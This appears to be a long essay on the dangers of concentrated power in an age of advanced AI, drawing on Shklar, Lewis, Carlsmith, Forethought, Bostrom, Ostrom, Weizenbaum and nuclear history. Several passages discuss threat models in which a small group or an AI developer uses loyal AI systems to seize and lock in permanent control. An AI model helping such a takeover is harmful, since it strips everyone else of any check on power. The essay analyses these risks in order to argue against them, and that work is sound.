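Judith Shklar, a political theorist whose family fled Latvia when she was a child, argued in her 1989 essay *The Liberalism of Fear* that politics should first prevent cruelty by the strong against the weak, and the fear that such cruelty creates. This mattered more to her than defining perfect freedom. She also assumed that some of those who govern will be brutal unless something stops them. It follows from these two claims that nobody should hold unchecked power.

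Leopold's rule in the Congo is an example of what Shklar feared. Another is the rule of Jean-Bédel Bokassa, who crowned himself emperor of Central Africa in 1977. He had schoolchildren arrested and killed for protesting against having to wear uniforms made by his wife's company.

Cruel people may seek power, rather than power making people cruel, in which case we could simply choose better rulers. To separate these explanations, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues assigned power at random in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*. At a Swiss business school, they made 162 students leaders, each with one or three followers. A leader could leave everyone's pay alone or gain 50 points by costing the followers 60. Some leaders could also gain 150 by costing them 180. Among leaders with one follower and no extra option, about 39% enriched themselves at the follower's expense. The share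 was 61% with three followers, 59% with one follower and the extra option, and 78% with three followers and the extra option.

In a second experiment, the researchers first asked everyone what a responsible leader would do. Only 3% said he would enrich himself this way. Among the leaders who had rejected that choice, 47% of those with little power kept their word throughout the later rounds, compared with 19% of those given more power. Leaders who scored high on a test of honesty behaved better at the start, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of extra power.

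These experiments may partly measure temptation. When a leader had three followers instead of one, each follower lost 20 points rather than 60, and the extra option offered three times as much money. The result still matters because real power also usually brings bigger prizes and more victims. But we can't learn much about massacres from experiments in which students divide small sums of money.

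Other research suggests that "power corrupts" is too simple. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025) combined the results of 432 papers with nearly 270,000 participants and found that people with more power paid more attention to rewards, felt better and acted with less restraint. In *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), Tyler Sabey, who led the study, compares power to caffeine because it strengthens tendencies people already have, including helpfulness and aggression. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 48 papers and found that temporarily feeling powerful had no significant overall effect on how much people helped others.

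This doesn't refute Shklar's argument, because she claimed only that some rulers will be brutal. Sabey recommends choosing and training people carefully before giving them power. This is sensible for a company, which can dismiss a bad manager, but it helps little with a ruler nobody can remove.

### Do autocrats make countries richer?

A critic could also deny that preventing cruelty should come first. Poverty kills more people than torturers do, so some brutality might be acceptable from a strong ruler who ended poverty. People who make this argument often mention Lee Kuan Yew, who governed Singapore while it became rich.

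Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, looked for autocrats who raised economic growth among 617 autocrats in 133 countries between 1858 and 2010. Because some autocrats are in office during a boom by luck, they counted how many had growth so far above the world average that chance would produce it only 2.5% of the time, and how many had growth equally far below it. Among 1,000 autocrats, luck alone would produce 25 apparent successes and 25 apparent failures. The rates they found correspond to 33 successes and 68 failures. The number of successes could easily be due to luck, but the number of failures could not.

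Even the successful autocrats seem to have done little for growth. It was no different in the five or ten years after they took power than it had been just before. Growth fell after the unsuccessful ones took over. Under Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 1965 to 1997, income per person fell by more than half while he amassed about $5 billion. A ruler can do such damage without being greedy. Mao Zedong believed the Great Leap Forward would make China rich, but it led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

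Easterly and Pennings' *Shrinking dictators* finds that a country's average growth rate during a leader's time in office contains very little information about what that leader contributed to it. This weakens arguments based on growth against individual autocrats as well as for them.

Comparing kinds of government avoids some of this difficulty. In *The Personalist Penalty*, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) separated autocracies in which one person or a small elite holds power from those in which a party, legislature or army limits the leader. Between 1961 and 2010, average growth was 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.3% in autocracies with such limits, and 1.4% in those without. Over fifty years, one extra percentage point of growth a year makes a country 64% richer than it would otherwise have been. The gap remained in many of their tests after they allowed for how each economy was doing before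 the government changed. However, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, it appears with only some measures of one-man rule.

This evidence counts against putting power in very few hands, which is closer to the question here. It doesn't show that democracies grow faster than every kind of autocracy, because Singapore under Lee's party counts as an autocracy with limits. Growth also varies more among autocracies than among democracies, according to *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, a study of more than 180 states since 1789. Choosing an autocrat is therefore risky, and people usually can't vote him out if he governs badly.

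### Lewis's Conditioners

The British writer C. S. Lewis thought that science itself would eventually give a few people control over everyone who came after them. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he argued roughly as follows:

1. What we call humanity's power over nature is power that some people hold and can use over others. Whoever owns the aircraft can bomb those who don't.
2. Each generation also has power over later ones, because it shapes the world they are born into and what they learn to value.
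3. One generation may at last learn to shape human minds as it pleases, through eugenics, conditioning before birth, and education and propaganda based on a perfected psychology. All later generations will then be what it made them.
4. Only a small part of that generation will control the methods. The result will be the rule of "a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions".
5. These few, whom Lewis called the Conditioners, will regard morality as one more thing to manufacture, so it can't guide them in deciding what to manufacture.
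6. They will have only their own impulses to follow. Impulses come from nature, so the final conquest of nature will leave nature in charge of everyone.

Lewis believed in an objective morality that all cultures have partly recognised, which he called the Tao. He compared a traditional teacher to an old bird teaching young birds to fly, because the teacher is bound by the same morality that he passes on. He thought a Conditioner was more like a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes they know nothing about. Lewis concluded that ruling without tyranny requires a belief in objective value.

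The philosopher Joe Carlsmith answers Lewis in an essay from a series on AI and control. He objects that the first step of Lewis's argument treats one person's gain in power as always another's loss. A company that sells telephones gives its customers more options without oppressing anyone. But Carlsmith accepts Lewis's basic point that new tools often create new ways to dominate people.

Carlsmith objects mainly to the third step, where Lewis assumes that people whose values someone else chose must be less free. Suppose you can create either Alice, who cares only about making paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy and beauty and would be glad to be alive. If you choose Bob, you haven't rewired Alice's brain, because Alice never existed. Bob makes his own decisions, for his own reasons, as everyone else does. Carlsmith asks readers to imagine learning that some powerful being had created them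 because they would pursue their present goals. They would be as free to quit their jobs as they were the day before.

Other critics doubt the fifth step. Jordan (2008), in *The Invention of Man*, points out that anyone who chooses among impulses is already using values he has, so the Conditioners could not start without values. Lewis had anticipated this objection. He wrote that duty can't be the judge when duty is what they are deciding about. Carlsmith replies that someone with the power to stop loving joy and start loving cruelty can refuse without relying on an objective morality, because he loves joy now and can see what would happen to it.

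Lewis also gives no reason to think objective morality exists. He argues that without it there would be only tyranny, which is only a reason to hope it exists. If it doesn't, rulers who believe in it are tyrants by Lewis's own standard, and their false confidence makes the tyranny harder to notice. His standard would then also condemn ordinary parents. A Roman father who teaches his son that it is sweet to die for his country is shaping the boy's values, and without objective morality, he does so only because he wants to.

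Carlsmith thinks there probably isn't an objective morality, though he is less sure than many of his readers. He still sees large differences between ways of influencing people. It matters whether they consent, whether they understand what is happening and whether they can leave. Arguing with someone is different from editing his brain, even if both change his mind. Carlsmith adds that objective morality wouldn't make forcible editing acceptable anyway, just as believing in Christianity doesn't commit anyone to the Inquisition. (He worries that training an AI system may resemble brainwashing if the system has interests that matter morally, because training changes a mind that already exists.)

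These objections seem to defeat Lewis's claim that choosing the values of future people always enslaves them, but they don't make it safe for a few people to do the choosing. Carlsmith imagines a dictator who fills the future with happy, loyal copies of himself, and still calls this tyranny. It is hard to explain why using Pettit's argument, since a dead dictator can't interfere with anybody. It seems wrong because one man decided what everyone would be like, when many other people had an equal claim to a say. Carlsmith therefore wants such decisions to wait until humanity is wiser and can make them fairly and inclusively.

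### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Lewis's Conditioners would lock in a set of values, because nobody who came later could change what they had chosen. A simpler argument against lock-in than his is that people today are probably making serious moral mistakes, as every earlier society did. Such mistakes come to light when people who disagree can speak and eventually change things. A small group with permanent control could prevent this, so its mistakes would last.

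Philadelphia's Quakers expelled Benjamin Lay in 1738 for denouncing slaveholders among them. Twenty years later, they began to discipline members who bought and sold slaves. Lay had no power, but he could publish a book and make scenes at meetings, and the people he persuaded later gained influence. *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) describes a more general argument by the philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen that society benefits from having people who explore unusual moral visions, because a few of these visions turn out to be real advances, though most are mistaken.

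Lock-in would also prevent people from changing their minds in ways they would be glad of. Even someone who doubts that morality is objective, and so may deny that there are moral mistakes, has probably changed his mind about something and been glad of it.

An open society can also change for the worse, as Germany did in 1933, and this objection is harder to answer. Some lock-in would be good. A permanent ban on slavery is one example, and West Germany's 1949 constitution put a few principles, such as human dignity and democracy, beyond amendment. But those principles protect people's ability to change nearly everything else, so they differ from a ruler's attempt to fix all values at once.

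The last premise, that a small group could make its control permanent, is the least certain. The Nazis said their regime would last a thousand years, but it lasted twelve. A group that controlled the whole world with loyal AI systems might avoid what ended earlier regimes, but nobody knows whether such control could last.

### How many people should hold power?

In *The value of moral diversity* (April 2026), a researcher at Forethought tried to work out how the number of people in power affects how good the future will be. The paper assumes that these people differ as much as randomly chosen humans do, and that they divide up the resources of space after AI has advanced enormously.

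One of its models has three kinds of people. "Bodhisattvas" want to use as much of space as possible in the way that is actually best. "Rivals" want the same resources for something incompatible. "Easygoers" want a pleasant life nearby and will give up distant galaxies cheaply. With *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, the share of the possible value that people achieve is

*B* ÷ (*B* + *R*)

and it is zero if there are no bodhisattvas. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. A single ruler will almost certainly be neither. As the group grows, it becomes likelier to include a bodhisattva, and after that extra people make little difference on average.

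Forethought also considers "destroyers", any one of whom might ruin everything for everyone. It guesses that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million is a destroyer. The last column of this table assumes one in 100,000.

| People who hold power | Average share of possible value | The same, with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
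| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1 million | 50% | almost 0% |

In this model, having more rulers helps only because they can trade. If each ruler used an equal share of space as he liked, without trading, bodhisattvas would control one part in 10,000 on average, whether there was one ruler or a million. The outcome would be more extreme with a single ruler, because bodhisattvas would control either all of space or none of it.

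Larger groups could also pay for things that everyone values a little. Suppose each person values a dollar spent on some shared good only a thousandth as much as a dollar spent on their own private project. If 100 people each give a dollar, each gets 10 cents' worth of benefit, so they won't agree to it. If 10,000 people do, each gets 10 dollars' worth. Forethought thinks this effect could make it useful to have up to about a million people in power.

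People may also think better when their equals disagree with them. A lone dictator hears mostly flattery, including from AI systems. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from having between ten and a hundred rulers instead of one, though it might take about 10,000 people to include someone who would properly develop a neglected moral idea.

Putting these effects together, Forethought estimates that the best number is between 10,000 and a million, and suspects that the true answer is higher. The estimate depends heavily on guesses, such as how common bodhisattvas are, which Forethought says could be anywhere from one person in four to one in a million. Forethought also warns that a real ruling group would be much less varied than a random sample, since fifty executives from one company might add little more diversity than one. The most useful conclusion is probably that a coup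 by a handful of people would be much worse than many thousands of rich people having too much influence.

If a million people shared power, they would be about one in 8,000 of those now alive, and everyone else would still live under domination, so this is not an argument for democracy. Forethought says it left out unfairness and illegitimacy, and that including them would favour spreading power more widely.

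### The case for a single strong power

Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that one person could destroy so much, but if it is possible, spreading power widely could be fatal. Thomas Hobbes had a similar fear about ordinary violence. In *Leviathan* (1651), which he wrote in exile during the English Civil War, he argued that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a trick or with help from others. Without a government, each person therefore has reason to attack first, even if nearly everyone would prefer peace, and nobody can rely on promises because nobody enforces them. Hobbes concluded that people should submit to a single authority strong enough to frighten them all. He thought dividing this authority between a king and a parliament led to civil war, which he considered worse than almost any ruler.

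Anyone who has lived through a civil war may agree with Hobbes, but John Locke thought it foolish to protect yourself from polecats and foxes by putting yourself in the power of a lion. Hobbes's answer to this kind of worry was that a king has no reason to ruin his people because his own wealth and strength come from theirs. That answer fails for a ruler whose AI systems do the work and the fighting. Divided government has also turned out to be more stable than Hobbes expected. Blattman and colleagues found some evidence that one-man regimes suffer more conflict than autocracies with limits on the leader.

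Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on risks to humanity's survival, made a more modern case for concentrated power in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most inventions so far have been useful or mixed, but one might destroy any civilisation that discovers it. It was lucky that making an atomic bomb takes scarce material and large factories. Suppose anyone could build one at home, and one person in ten million wanted to use it. In a world of eight billion people, that would be 800 attackers. Even if police stopped 99% of them, eight cities would still be destroyed.

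Preventing this might take constant surveillance of everyone and a world authority able to enforce it in every country. Bostrom described a system in which people wear cameras and microphones all the time, and he acknowledged that a tyrant could use the same system. His argument is serious because ordinary checks on power would weaken the protection. For example, a search that takes a court a month to approve can't stop an attack planned for the next day.

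If such a technology exists, people will probably have to give up some freedom, but the surveillance system need not be controlled by a few. Many countries could run it jointly, with inspectors overseeing its operators. The failure of the Baruch Plan shows how hard it is to agree on such an arrangement, even for a weapon that only states could build. But a surveillance system controlled by a few would itself be one of the dangerous inventions Bostrom describes, so the two risks have to be weighed against each other. Until there is good evidence that anyone can build such a weapon, it seems rash to accept certain domination to avoid it.

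Some people who worry about AI argue more narrowly that a few careful developers would be safer than many racing each other. Suppose each developer of very powerful AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. With one developer, the risk is 5%. With ten, if their risks are independent, it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If competition leads each developer to skip safety tests, doubling its risk to 10%, the total rises to about 65%. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled such a race mathematically and found that adding teams can increase the danger. A single developer with a long lead would have time to stop and fix a problem.

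On these numbers, someone who cares about survival should want fewer developers, but it is hard to choose which ones. Winning a race is no evidence of being careful, and every competitor can tell itself that it is the responsible one and so must win, which speeds up the race. People with power also find it easier to excuse themselves. *Does power corrupt the mind?*, from the Shanghai business school CEIBS, describes earlier studies in which people with more power tended to stop following rules and judge by results instead when that would benefit them. A developer that says it had to take control to keep everyone safe is reasoning in the same way.

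A society could also limit who builds dangerous AI without letting the builders rule. It could license one or two projects, have outsiders inspect them, and let courts and legislatures close them. The developers would then have a monopoly only on building such AI. This answers much of the argument for giving power to a careful few, provided the inspectors, courts and legislatures keep enough power to enforce the limits.

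In emergencies, the Roman Republic could appoint a dictator with nearly complete authority for up to six months, and for about three centuries the dictators gave up their power on time. Their soldiers were mostly farmers who expected to go home. Sulla and Julius Caesar later took the office without a real time limit, and their armies were loyal to them personally.

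## Which books and papers help, and which famous examples fail

The April 2026 reading list recommends four writers on the stakes of power: C. S. Lewis, Thurston, the physicist J. D. Bernal and the novelist C. P. Snow. Whether they are worth reading depends on the researcher's question. Mann and Lukes are good for recognising power, and Acemoglu and Johnson for working out who gains from a machine. Bernal is worth reading on how a group of experts might escape everyone else's control.

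### Bernal's human zoo

In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), Bernal asked why no aristocracy had ever permanently pulled away from the rest of humanity. He answered that aristocrats differed from other people only superficially and were not moving further ahead, so they fell or everyone else caught up. He thought scientists might be different. He had written in an earlier chapter that mechanical changes give more and more power to the people who bring them about.

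In Bernal's forecast, scientists begin as advisers. As psychology improves, force matters less and advice matters more, until the advisers in effect govern. Most people live comfortably, in "perfect docility under the appearance of perfect freedom". About a tenth of the population, the scientists and those who think like them, rebuild their own bodies and move into space. By the time anyone else becomes alarmed, it is too late to stop them. The earth might turn into a "human zoo", so well run that the people in it never notice they are in one. Bernal gave his general scheme about an even chance.

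He also called wide recruitment the surest way to avoid a permanent split between scientists and the rest of society. Science needed more and more outsiders, for routine laboratory work and as a source of talent, and scientists still felt that they belonged with everyone else. He expected these ties to weaken with time, and AI that did the laboratory work would weaken them faster.

Bernal, a communist, doubted that a capitalist state would let a scientific corporation grow rich enough to run its largest experiments without consulting anyone. His main mistake was to expect this only under a future Soviet government. Private companies in the United States now keep their strongest AI models to themselves.

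### What Snow says about power

In *The Two Cultures*, Snow (1959), who had trained as a scientist, complained that scientists and literary intellectuals had almost stopped talking to one another. He and his colleagues had interviewed more than 30,000 British scientists and engineers, few of whom read much literature. At literary gatherings he sometimes asked who could describe the second law of thermodynamics, and nobody could. He thought this was like asking who had read a work of Shakespeare. According to Physics World, critics have accused him of stereotyping and of having a vague idea of culture.

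Snow's main claim about power is that the traditional, literary culture "manages the western world". He did not explain how it does so, or who could overrule the managers. He also thought the Soviet Union had a narrower gap between the literary and scientific cultures and had judged its need for engineers better than Britain had. But Soviet voters had only one candidate to choose from, so a country can apparently narrow this gap without giving anyone a check on its rulers. Snow also wanted politicians and the whole community to know enough science to follow what scientists are talking about. This is his most useful point for AI governance, because people can't contest a decision they don't understand.

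*If I Were Emperor of New AI Safety Researcher Training* is mostly unfair to complain that these texts offer an apology instead of an answer. Snow wanted broader education, and he wanted rich countries to send capital and engineers to poor ones, including ten to twenty thousand engineers to India alone. Thurston wanted civilian money for mathematics, and Lewis wanted people to believe in objective morality. Bernal did not apologise, and wrote that the human zoo should please both sides.

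A fairer complaint is that these writers seldom explain why powerful people would adopt their remedies. Snow was certain that the gap between rich and poor countries would disappear by 2000 because the poor had noticed it. The poor had noticed, but the gap still existed in 2000.

### Simplified records

The same list also recommends three books with more practical advice. One is *Seeing Like a State* (1998) by James C. Scott, who linked grain to the first states in a later book. The 1998 book helps explain why large official plans go wrong.

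Scott began with German forests. In the eighteenth century, officials wanted to know how much timber they could sell, so they counted usable wood and ignored everything else that grew there. Foresters then planted forests to match the records, with a single species in straight rows. The first crop of spruce did very well because it used nutrients that the old mixed forest had built up in the soil. The second grew much worse, with output falling by 20 to 30% in some places.

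Scott called this kind of simplification "legibility". Surnames, land registers and standard measures let an official in the capital see people and property that only neighbours had understood before. He thought it led to disaster when planners had great confidence in their science, the state was willing to use force, and the population was too weak to resist. Between 1973 and 1976, Tanzania's government moved at least five million people into planned villages, often far from the fields they knew, and food production suffered. Scott advised planners to take small steps, prefer ones they can undo, and expect surprises.

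The main weakness of Scott's *Seeing Like a State* is that he chose state plans that failed, though he acknowledged that health officials need simple records to trace an epidemic. The book is also harder to apply to AI. Clerks simplified because they could handle only a few categories, whereas an AI system could read every farmer's messages. A future government might therefore know the local details that Scott's planners missed and still be just as willing to use force.

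His argument applies well to AI regulation, though. If a law covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, developers have a reason to build dangerous models just below the limit.

### Sharing a pasture

Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) is about how people can share something valuable without a single owner. Many economists had assumed they couldn't. Suppose ten families share a meadow. An extra cow earns its owner 100 francs but ruins 300 francs' worth of grass, or 30 francs for each family. The owner comes out 70 francs ahead, so every family adds a cow, and each ends up 200 francs worse off. The usual remedies were to divide the meadow into private plots or put the government in charge.

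Ostrom, a political scientist, collected cases in which the users had solved the problem themselves. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let each family send only as many cows to the summer pasture as it could feed through the winter. Neighbours could check this fairly easily. A local official fined anyone who sent too many cows, and kept half the fine.

Ostrom used such cases to identify eight conditions that successful arrangements tended to meet. The conditions include clear rules about who may use the resource, a way for users to change the rules, people who watch for cheating and answer to the users, and penalties that start small and rise for repeat offenders.

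Critics object that Elinor Ostrom paid too little attention to unequal power within the groups she studied and between those groups and outsiders. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, the rules kept newcomers off the common land even if they bought property there. Five AI companies could similarly meet several of her conditions by agreeing on clear membership, shared rules, inspections and rising fines, while everyone else had no say. The groups she studied were also small, with at most about 15,000 people, who usually expected to keep living near one another.

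### Weizenbaum and the right to refuse

In the mid-1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a program called ELIZA that imitated a psychotherapist. It searched the user's sentence for key words and turned the sentence back into a question. A remark about someone's mother might prompt a request to hear more about the family. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him write the program, asked him to leave the room while she used it. Some psychiatrists thought such programs could treat patients.

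This alarmed him, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that computers should not do some jobs even if they can. He thought a judge or a therapist needs an understanding of people that comes only from living a human life. The April 2026 list recommends the book for its evidence of how easily ELIZA fooled people, but its argument about institutions is more useful here. Weizenbaum thought computers had arrived just in time to save large American organisations from having to change. An agency with more paperwork than it could handle might have had to simplify its rules or hand decisions to local offices, but with a computer it could carry on as before.

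He also told researchers to ask who would use their work. Computer scientists were then developing speech recognition with military money, and he warned that it would make it much easier for governments to listen to telephone calls. The Stasi needed people to listen to calls, which suggests that he was right to worry.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", called Weizenbaum's book moralistic and incoherent in a 1976 review. He objected that Weizenbaum never said clearly which research was wrong, and that vague but passionate moral rules invite authoritarian abuse because somebody has to decide what they forbid. This is a good criticism, because anyone who wants AI developers or AI models to refuse some work needs to be able to specify which work.

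### Lepore's artificial state

In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, the American historian Jill Lepore asks how people came to accept government by calculation. She defines the artificial state as "the rule of humans by machines manufactured by corporations" (quoted in Szalai, 2026, *Rule by automation*) and traces it to a sensible wish for efficient government. In her account, officials counted people in a census, then gave them identification numbers, and data and prediction gradually replaced argument and voting.

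In *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of ‘the artificial state’* (Simon, 2026), Lepore credits the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the idea that totalitarianism and automation both make people superfluous. Lepore thinks a handful of billionaires now steer the system, and that many of them have mistaken science fiction's warnings for instructions. Kavenna writes in *The Ghost in the Machine* that Lepore counts technological determinism among the assumptions behind the artificial state.

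Reviewers of Lepore's *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* admired its history more than its advice. Szalai doubts that better reading skills would save Silicon Valley's leaders, or the rest of us, and finds Lepore a little sentimental about the democracy we are losing. One reviewer quoted on Book Marks complains that her only advice to readers is to unplug. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, also excerpted there, thinks she is more interested in ideas than in the institutions that let machines rule.

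Frey's objection seems the most important. The book is a good source on what Mann calls ideological power, but the fact that people misread novels doesn't explain why nobody stops them. People can also gain such power without science fiction's influence, as Leopold II did when he took control of the Congo.

### Did the stirrup create feudalism?

Some of the best-known examples in this field are among the least reliable. In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the American historian Lynn White argued that the stirrup produced feudalism. He wrote that it reached the Franks, who ruled much of western Europe, in the early eighth century, and that it let a rider hold a lance under his arm and strike with the whole weight of a galloping horse. In his account, the Frankish leader Charles Martel saw the advantage, but horsemen were expensive, so he seized church land and gave it to men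 who would fight for him on horseback. Their descendants became a ruling class of knights.

Historians soon rebutted this argument. In 1963 Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton argued that White had built a large theory on very little evidence. In 1970 Bernard Bachrach pointed out that archaeologists had found stirrups in few Frankish warriors' graves from the period, and that Martel had relied largely on infantry and sieges. The lance charge came much later. The Bayeux Tapestry, from the late eleventh century, still shows many Norman horsemen throwing their spears or stabbing overarm.

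Other peoples had stirrups without developing feudalism, including the Avars, who had brought them to central Europe in the sixth century. Feudalism itself is also in doubt. Susan Reynolds argued in 1994 that much of what we call feudalism was a tidy system later lawyers read back into a messier past.

White was more careful than many people who repeat his story. He wrote that a new device only opens a door and does not compel anyone to enter, an image Roland and Dafoe later used. But even this weaker claim hardly fits the Franks if few of them had stirrups and nobody yet charged with a lance.

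### The low bridges of Long Island

Langdon Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) made another story famous. Robert Moses, who controlled much of New York's public building for decades, put unusually low bridges over Long Island's parkways, some with only nine feet of clearance. Winner wrote that Moses did this to keep out buses, so that poor and black New Yorkers who had no cars could not easily reach his park at Jones Beach. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, which relied partly on Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers.

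In 1999 the sociologist Bernward Joerges pointed out that the law already banned buses and lorries from the parkways, as on many similar roads elsewhere. Low bridges were also cheaper and suited the rural look that designers wanted. The same year, Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper produced a timetable and reported that buses did go to Jones Beach by other roads.

By Dahl's test of power, the bridges themselves made almost no difference, because the ban kept buses off the parkway whatever the height of the bridges. But Shapiro told Caro that a law is easy to change and a bridge is hard to tear down. On that reasoning, the bridges would have mattered if someone had lifted the ban, which nobody did.

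Moses may still have meant to exclude people. In 2017 the historian Thomas Campanella measured bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway and found an average clearance of about 108 inches, compared with more than 120 on two similar roads north of the city. This supports Shapiro's account of the motive but doesn't show that the bridges kept anyone away.

Winner's wider argument holds without the bridge example. Another of his examples, a tomato harvester developed by researchers at the University of California, shows that a design can ruin small farmers without anyone plotting against them. The machine was so expensive that only large farms could use it profitably. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and thousands of farm workers lost their jobs.

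He also made a bolder claim, that a few technologies require a particular political order. His clearest example was the atomic bomb, which he thought needs a strict chain of command. He was partly right. Any government will guard its bombs closely, but the technology doesn't require one president to decide alone whether to use them, and Congress could require a second person's agreement.

For AI, looking for design choices like the tomato harvester's is more promising. For example, whether a military model refuses an illegal order depends on its training, and a buyer may never see what the developer chose. Researchers can test such a choice by changing the training and checking what the model does.

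### What 43 studies took from nuclear history

Nuclear weapons are the comparison that AI researchers take most seriously. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from them. Some study scientists' first attempts to control the bomb in the 1940s, and others study deterrence between rival powers, or treaties and international bodies. The newest work looks at how governments regulate the safety of nuclear power stations.

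Hatz thinks comparing AI with nuclear weapons can be useful in three ways, but accepts the differences that critics often cite when they reject the comparison. AI is software with thousands of uses, private companies lead its development, and nothing like Hiroshima has convinced governments of the danger.

The comparison with nuclear weapons provides useful concepts, such as deterrence. Cold War strategists held that neither superpower would attack if both would be destroyed, and some writers now suggest that countries could deter one another from racing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the computers involved. The comparison also provides warnings. The philosopher Toby Ord noted that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its heavy security. He concluded that AI developers should not leave safety research until just before they build a very powerful system,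 because rivals would be close behind and they would have little time. The comparison also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because in 1946 governments seriously considered giving an international body control of every dangerous nuclear plant.

The last use seems weaker than the others. Serious people in the 1940s also proposed a preventive war against the Soviet Union, and their support doesn't make it a better idea now. Hatz included only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so her review is good evidence of how researchers use the comparison, but it can't show that their recommendations are right. She also reports several researchers' warning that there was only one early nuclear age, and nobody can rerun it with different decisions.

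The historical examples a writer chooses can determine the conclusion. In *AI Needs You* (2024), Verity Harding, a former policy chief at Google DeepMind, uses the space race, test-tube babies and the early internet to argue that democracies can guide new technology. The review essay *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) calls these "curious examples", because one man now dominates the American space programme and the open internet also spread tools of surveillance. Fertility treatment had an unusually clear purpose, so Britain could set a simple limit by banning experiments on embryos more than fourteen days old, but it is hard to think of an equally simple limit for AI.

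### Comparing chips with uranium

Hatz's findings, together with the trouble over stirrups and bridges, suggest a short procedure for anyone who wants to argue from history:

1. Write down the question that the comparison should answer.
2. Check the old story, beginning with the historians who reject it.
3. Explain step by step what caused the outcome.
4. List the differences, and pick out those that would break this chain of causes.
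5. Look for another case that points the other way.
6. Decide what evidence would make you give up the comparison.

One proposal is to control advanced computer chips as governments control uranium. A reader assessing it might ask whether inspectors could stop a country from secretly building a dangerous AI system.

The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear plants since the early 1960s, and only a few countries have built bombs in that time. But in the 1980s Iraq ran a secret bomb programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and they learned the programme's full extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

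When nuclear inspections work, it is because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes a large plant. Inspectors measure the material at known plants. A government that wants to cheat has to divert some of it or build another plant in secret, which is slow, expensive and risky.

Advanced chips fit part of this account because they are physical objects, developers need many of them, and few companies can make them. AI's peaceful uses, which critics often mention, matter less than they seem to, because uranium also fuels power stations. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation, but that might only make inspections more expensive. Hatz cites Mauricio Baker, who thinks inspections could work if inspectors focused on hardware and governments developed the methods in advance.

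The comparison with uranium fails once an AI model has been trained. A thief can copy a stolen model as often as he likes, whereas a uranium thief has only the amount he took. Copying also leaves the original in place, so the developer can't discover the theft by finding something missing, as the owner of uranium can. The thief needs some chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it.

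A stolen model is more like a biological weapon than like uranium, because a small sample of a germ can grow into any amount. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop them. So the comparison with uranium supports counting chips to find large training projects, but it helps little once a model has leaked, and it wouldn't help at all if developers learned to train a dangerous model on a few hundred ordinary chips.
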